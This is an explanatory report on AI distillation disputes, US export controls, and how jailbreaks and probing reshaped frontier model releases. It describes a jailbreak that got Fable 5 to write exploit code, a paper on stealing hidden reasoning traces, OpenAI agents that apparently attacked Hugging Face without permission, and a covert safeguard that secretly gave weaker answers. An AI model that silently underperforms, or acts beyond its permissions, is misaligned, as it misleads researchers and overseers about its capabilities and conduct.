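On 19 November a Commerce Department rule on overseas computing took effect. American rules already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in another country, such as Malaysia. The department now requires licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, an operator that already has the chips may also need a licence before it starts using them for such a customer.

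On 1 December the department issued guidance for operators that were already serving these customers. Some must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. It won't be clear how strict the rule is until officials have decided some of these cases. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the measures in the defence bill, also has provisions against remote access. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributes those provisions to the White House.

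Supporters argue that limits on chips and limits on distillation work best together because they affect different stages of training. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, takes enormous computing power. Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve particular kinds of problem, usually takes less and benefits most from another model's answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation would therefore affect some companies' intermediate releases sooner, while limits on rented chips would mainly hold back the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

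The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. If each of the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens. Training a model on them once would take 2% of the computing power needed to pretrain the same model on 15 trillion tokens. A company short of chips could easily do that, so chip controls alone wouldn't stop distillation. Reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained writes many answers of its own, can take far more computing power.

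The rule will affect some companies more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres with Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. Chan expects the American lead to grow at first, but he thinks the move to Chinese chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions and reduce American leverage over them.

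### American developers compare notes

When one developer spots a fake identity or payment method, it helps the others to know about it. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share such information, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Some of this sharing takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three belong.

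Just Security writes that they shared less than they might have because they weren't sure what competition law allowed. Competitors who exchange information can use it to fix prices or shut out a newcomer. American courts usually weigh the benefits of such exchanges against the harm to competition, and Just Security expects a narrow exchange about fraudulent accounts to pass. But each exchange needs its own legal judgement, and company lawyers tend to be cautious.

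The government has solved a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that competition law shouldn't get in the way of companies legitimately sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress protected such sharing by law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security article's author works, has asked the two agencies for a statement covering distillation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in the year. Huizenga's bill would give developers a confidential channel to the Commerce Department, but IAPS points out that it doesn't address competition law.

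An exemption would make it easier for one developer's mistaken suspicion to spread to the others. A researcher wrongly suspected of copying, or a start-up that competes with all the developers, could lose access to every leading American model within hours. Congress could limit the danger by covering only technical evidence of fraud, such as network addresses and stolen card numbers, and by requiring each company to investigate before it bans anyone.

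### Beijing's reply

Chinese officials deny the April accusation and defend distillation as a standard technique. It is one, and NSTM-4 also recognises legitimate distillation. But the dispute is about permission and false identities, which a general defence of the technique doesn't address.

China can also point out that American companies train on Chinese models, as Thinking Machines has done with Moonshot's Kimi. Copying therefore goes both ways, though that doesn't excuse fake accounts. Huizenga's bill strengthens the Chinese complaint because it protects only American-owned models, so an American company could use false identities to distil a closed Chinese model without breaking the proposed law.

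Just Security hopes that the threat of sanctions will produce a bargain in which the Chinese companies give up their account networks and make commitments that the United States can verify, and Washington doesn't impose the sanctions. It therefore wants the president to be allowed, but not required, to impose them. Verification would be difficult. American developers could see whether the suspicious traffic stopped, but not whether a company had started buying transcripts from someone else. Inspectors would need to see the company's training data to check that, and OpenAI hasn't given that kind of access to its own data even to American assessors it invited.

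### Who gains, and what would justify sanctions

The developers have a commercial interest in calling copying a security problem. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worry about imitations that undercut their prices and take their customers. If the government treats copying as a security threat, the developers may get intelligence about their rivals, and copiers may face penalties that no court would award for a broken contract. IAPS also proposes barring federal agencies from using the models of companies that Washington identifies as copiers, with exceptions for research and national security. That would remove some of the developers' cheapest competitors from a large market.

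None of this refutes the concern about copied models without safeguards, but some of the other security arguments are weaker. Hansen argues that slowing China down would give American companies more time to make AI safe, and she begins with the attack on Hugging Face. American models carried out that attack, so a law against copying wouldn't have prevented it. The extra time would also improve safety only if the companies used it for that purpose.

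Users of open models could lose a lot from sanctions. Just Security favours sanctions but warns that freezing a Chinese developer's assets would disrupt payments, hosting and licences, and would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on the developer's open-weight models. A business that downloaded Kimi last year could keep running it, but might not know whether it could still pay for support or rely on the licence. American cloud companies would have to check their customers against the sanctions list. The copied skills would keep spreading among Chinese developers through open weights and published methods, which sanctions on a few companies can't easily stop.

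Even an unlikely penalty can deter copying if it is large enough. In the invented example of the rival firm, copying brought an expected gain of $17.1 million. If sanctions would cost the firm $500 million, raising the chance of sanctions by about 3.4 percentage points would cancel that gain. But the threat deters a firm only if copying makes sanctions more likely, so a company that is already on the Entity List, or expects Washington to put it there regardless, has little reason to stop.

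For the same reason, the evidence must distinguish the copiers from other Chinese companies. Before it freezes a company's property, the government should be able to show who controlled the accounts, that they lied to get them, and that the answers were used to train a model. Account and payment records could prove the first two, but the third requires other evidence, such as training records, a former employee's testimony or a developer's watermark in the finished model. A penalty based on national security should also require proof that the company was trying to copy dangerous skills, such as hacking.

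Just Security concedes that the public evidence doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese company's work. Some of the missing proof may be in classified files or in the developers' own records. The government could let independent reviewers with security clearance examine both and publish their conclusions without the confidential details. The reviewers might also catch mistakes like the one in the joint advisory's list of distilled models.

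## How probing changed the way models are released

Developers can change what they release, and to whom, while Congress and the courts decide whether copying a model breaks the law. Since 2023, the leading American developers have told customers less about how their models work, checked who those customers are, and limited the most dangerous capabilities to approved users. Outside probing caused some of these changes, and competition, politics or the developers' own safety tests caused others. Where a developer gave no reason for a change, any link to probing is an inference.

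### A leak and a secret design, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, where anyone could get them. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to the public. Its licence allowed most businesses to use the model but forbade them to train other language models on its answers.

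The leak may have influenced Meta's decision to open Llama 2. Meta had learned that it couldn't keep weights private by vetting researchers one at a time, and that programmers outside the company would improve an open model without being paid. But Meta didn't give the leak as its reason. It makes its money from advertising and had already published a lot of AI research, so it might have opened Llama 2 anyway.

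OpenAI became more secretive. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it omitted the model's size, design, training data and training method from the technical report, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

Rivals could learn GPT-3's size from OpenAI's own paper, so the obvious way to protect GPT-4 was to stop publishing such details. Probing therefore doesn't explain OpenAI's decision to withhold them, though the secrecy did make probing more worthwhile. A year later, Carlini's group had to work out the width of OpenAI's newer models from their answers, whereas OpenAI had published GPT-3's width.

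### OpenAI hides its reasoning and DeepSeek shows its own

OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1, from the day it released a preview in September 2024. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons. OpenAI wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating someone. This works only if the model reasons freely, so OpenAI didn't train the reasoning to follow its content rules. Because the reasoning might then break those rules, OpenAI didn't want customers to read it.

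OpenAI hid o1's reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage by making the model harder to copy. Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer, wrote on Reddit in January 2025 that showing all of the reasoning leads to "competitive distillation". Nobody outside OpenAI had seen o1's reasoning when the company hid it, so it was guarding against copying it expected.

Users began trying to extract the hidden text within days. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI emailed some of them, telling them to stop or they could lose access to the model. One of them, Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, complained that the policy hindered safety research.

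In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which showed its reasoning in full. DeepSeek also published the weights, under a licence that lets people train other models on R1's answers, and trained six smaller models that way itself. Customers could now compare R1 with an OpenAI model whose reasoning they paid for but couldn't read. Within two weeks Altman said OpenAI would show more detail, and credited R1 for the change. In February OpenAI introduced fuller summaries for its o3-mini model, but it still withheld the raw text for fear of copying.

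### Identity checks, an open model and a ban, 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using its most advanced models through the API. Someone had to show a government identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open thousands of accounts. OpenAI said it was responding to a small minority of developers who broke its usage rules, and didn't mention distillation. But it probably also wanted to deter copying, because it had accused DeepSeek of distillation less than three months earlier and also required verification for summaries of some models' reasoning.

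In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It knew that people would try to remove the models' refusals, so it first removed them from a test version, which it also trained to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. It released the models after concluding that even this version fell short of the level it calls "High". OpenAI said it ran this extra test because of what outsiders could do with the weights.

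In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries. It already refused to serve China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic said Chinese law could force such companies to share data with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation.

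An ownership rule works only if customers tell the truth about who owns them. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting that copiers reached Claude through resellers with networks of false accounts. In response, it had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the kinds people most often abused to set up false accounts. An independent researcher with little money is likely to depend on the same kinds of account.

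### Mythos for a few, Fable for the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale. According to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the company claimed the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic shared it with selected partners such as Apple and Nvidia so they could fix their software. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered it only to approved organisations, giving priority to companies that much of the internet depends on and to maintainers of open-source software (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

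Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what the model could do, not because outsiders had attacked it. But jailbreakers probably influenced the decision indirectly. If refusals were reliable, Anthropic could have trained Mythos to refuse hacking requests and sold it to everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough.

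Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept for approved partners, but much stricter filters. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that the filters sent requests on some topics to the older Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic designed these filters on the assumption that people would find jailbreaks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters should then reach only a harmless answer that they had blocked as a precaution. This margin also means that the filters refuse more reasonable requests from honest users.

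The company also began to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says staff need the records to study and stop jailbreaks, and acknowledges that the change was a real drawback with customers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports sharp criticism of the data policy, the filters and the price.

### Who had Fable 5 suspended, and why

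Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter giving the order, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of its kind of those powers. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

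Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies also contacted the administration that night or the next morning. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to block access, and Trump approved.

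The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. Another source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the jailbreak as an isolated case when it could have fixed the problem or paused access.

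The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says it gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all succeeded. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted.

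Outside probing led to the withdrawal of a frontier model, though people disagree about how serious the discovery was. The letter didn't give the details, so the evidence for the cause comes from Anthropic and unnamed sources. Amazon told Axios only that governments often ask its advice on security risks. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) notes that Anthropic wrote to senators two days before the order about copying by operators linked to Alibaba, but neither side gave copying as a reason for the suspension.

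Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some critics saw the order as another punishment. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said that a government had eventually believed Anthropic's repeated descriptions of its product as a weapon.

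The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to report any significant jailbreaks to them. One official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, an arrangement that someone familiar with the events called a "de-facto licensing regime".

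Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks would have graded the Amazon discovery on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attack would need, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the discovery would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the last two, since asking a model to find and fix flaws in a program takes little skill. With an agreed scale, the company and the government might have been able to discuss the risk in more specific terms that Friday.

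The suspension also limited when Moonshot could have collected the Fable 5 data that the American agencies say went into Kimi K3: about three days in June, and then from 1 July until it finished training the model.

### GPT-6 Astra arrives in stages

OpenAI's most restricted release began with the company's own tests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, based on recent internal evaluations and expert assessments. On 1 September it confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

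Two days later GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers in the following days, but kept the most powerful hacking features for a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with the restricted release of Mythos and says the first businesses were meant to use the time to address vulnerabilities. They had much less time than the nine weeks Anthropic left between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

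Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the extra safety work behind the delay was meant to stop malicious users from abusing the model and to stop the model from acting without permission. The second aim was probably partly a response to the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's own agents did the probing. OpenAI didn't blame outside probing for the delay.

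### Limits on editing a conversation

In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, resisted nearly all of the company's own test attacks on hidden reasoning. Anthropic limited what customers can change in a conversation.

When a customer's software sends back Claude's encrypted reasoning, the API for the affected models now checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages still match the ones that produced it. If they don't, the API rejects the request, unless the customer has chosen to have the reasoning dropped and let Claude answer without it. Anthropic first applied the check to accounts opened from 31 August, then in November to everyone who uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

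Anthropic gives distillation as the reason and calls editing earlier messages a "publicly documented" technique. It doesn't name the August paper, so the paper's influence is inferred. Anthropic had reported in February that Moonshot was trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, so it already had a reason to act before the paper appeared.

Anthropic designed the check to stop reasoning produced under one set of instructions from being used with another. It also causes errors in long programming sessions, which often involve shortening old messages, adding tools, or inserting a reminder and deleting it later, so Anthropic has had to provide other ways to do each of these. Dropping the reasoning avoids the error but can make Claude use considerably more tokens. The check would also block an experiment in which a researcher keeps a model's reasoning the same and changes one earlier instruction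 to see how much the answer depends on each.

Tying the reasoning to the account that produced it has a clearer benefit for customers, because it helps keep private information in the reasoning from reaching strangers when programmers share transcripts of their sessions, as they often do. It also makes it hard for a copier whose account Anthropic has banned to continue from a new one.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the techniques in Fable 5.2 reduce the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. No outsider has confirmed the figure. A reduction of that size would leave between 1.5 million and 15 million of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Even the lower number is 29 times as many examples as Stanford used to train Alpaca. Copying would be slower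 and more expensive, but a company with a strong base model could still learn a lot from what remained.

### What secrecy costs honest users

Fable 5's release also included a safeguard that users couldn't see. When someone asked for help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable could give a deliberately weaker answer without telling them. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company did tell users when its filters for hacking, biology or distillation were triggered, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*.

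Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* lists three methods Anthropic could use: changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal values as it worked, or using a slightly retrained version. None would show an error message or a different model's name, so a user would have had trouble noticing.

To explain the secrecy, Anthropic wrote that "visible safeguards can be probed", in a post quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that making a visible safeguard strong enough takes time, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and affect fewer honest users. Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day and said that flagged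 requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead. It warned that this could mean more false alarms.

A small share of all traffic can be a large share of one person's work. Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 tasks in AI development to find out how much it could speed up the building of new models. It would normally complete 80% of them. If a hidden safeguard affects 400 of the tasks and lowers the success rate on those to 30%, she measures

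0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

She would publish a figure that makes the model look less capable, and perhaps less dangerous, than it is. Another group might get a different figure from the same test because the safeguard reacted to its wording, and neither would know why. If the safeguard were visible, she could leave out the 400 tasks and report that the model completed 80% of the others.

Ordinary customers have a similar problem. A programmer who gets a poor answer may spend a day looking for a mistake in her own instructions. If she suspects that the developer is at fault, the developer can't easily prove her wrong.

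With Fable 5.2, Anthropic moved part of this limit into training. Help Net Security reports that the company held the model to about the level of Opus 5.5 in certain skills that could accelerate AI development. This is fairer than secretly altering some people's answers, because Anthropic announced the limit and it applies to every customer. Outsiders can also test it, if the filters let their questions through.

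When a developer hides a model's reasoning, outsiders can still measure what the model does, but they lose much of the evidence about why. If a university group saw behaviour like the attack on Hugging Face through an ordinary account, it would have at most a summary of the reasoning, written by another model, and that summary might omit the important sentence. A developer can't publish all the reasoning without helping people copy the model, but it could give raw reasoning to more outside researchers whose identities it has checked. That would help with safety testing but still leave the researchers dependent on the developer's permission.

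Developers also disclose less in their own documents. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 questions about matters such as data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. New questions and new companies may explain part of the fall, but Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it appeared in both editions.

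| Developer | Were its main models open-weight in 2025? | Score out of 100, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 95 |
| Anthropic | No | 46 |
| Google | No | 41 |
| OpenAI | No | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 32 |
| Meta | Yes | 31 |
| Alibaba | Mostly | 26 |

Fear of copying can't explain all of this. DeepSeek and Alibaba give away their weights yet score lower than Anthropic, partly because releasing weights doesn't disclose where the training data came from. Lawsuits from authors and publishers give developers a strong reason to keep their data sources secret, whether or not rivals are copying their models. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable model.

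### Why some developers still publish weights

Open weights help Chinese developers get round a lack of trust. A European bank might refuse to send customers' data to a server in China but be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. The developer also needs fewer chips, because users supply the computing power. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that keeping a model closed would protect its lead only briefly, and that publishing it earned respect and attracted talented people.

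Western developers have their own reasons for releasing model weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Meta didn't depend on selling access to models and didn't want to build its products on a competitor's closed system. He also argued that keeping weights closed wouldn't stop states such as China from getting them, because spies could steal them. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it said it wanted people to build on American models. The nonprofit AI2 publishes its training data and code as well as its weights so that other researchers can repeat its work.

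These releases make secrecy less useful to other developers. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but four months later DeepSeek published a capable reasoning model and a paper on its training. If a developer distils a closed model and publishes the result, people who never had an account with the original developer can also use the copied skills.

Restricted releases have the same limit. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. On that estimate, companies that used Mythos Preview to repair their software had until roughly August to November 2026 before anyone could download a similarly skilled model that no developer could switch off. For less advanced skills, the restriction may come too late. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 could already do what alarmed the government about Fable 5. Moonshot publishes the weights of its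 Kimi models.

Publishing weights also makes it easier for outsiders to test a model for signs of distillation. If the US government based sanctions on such tests, a Chinese company that had distilled an American model would have a good reason to withhold the weights of its next model.
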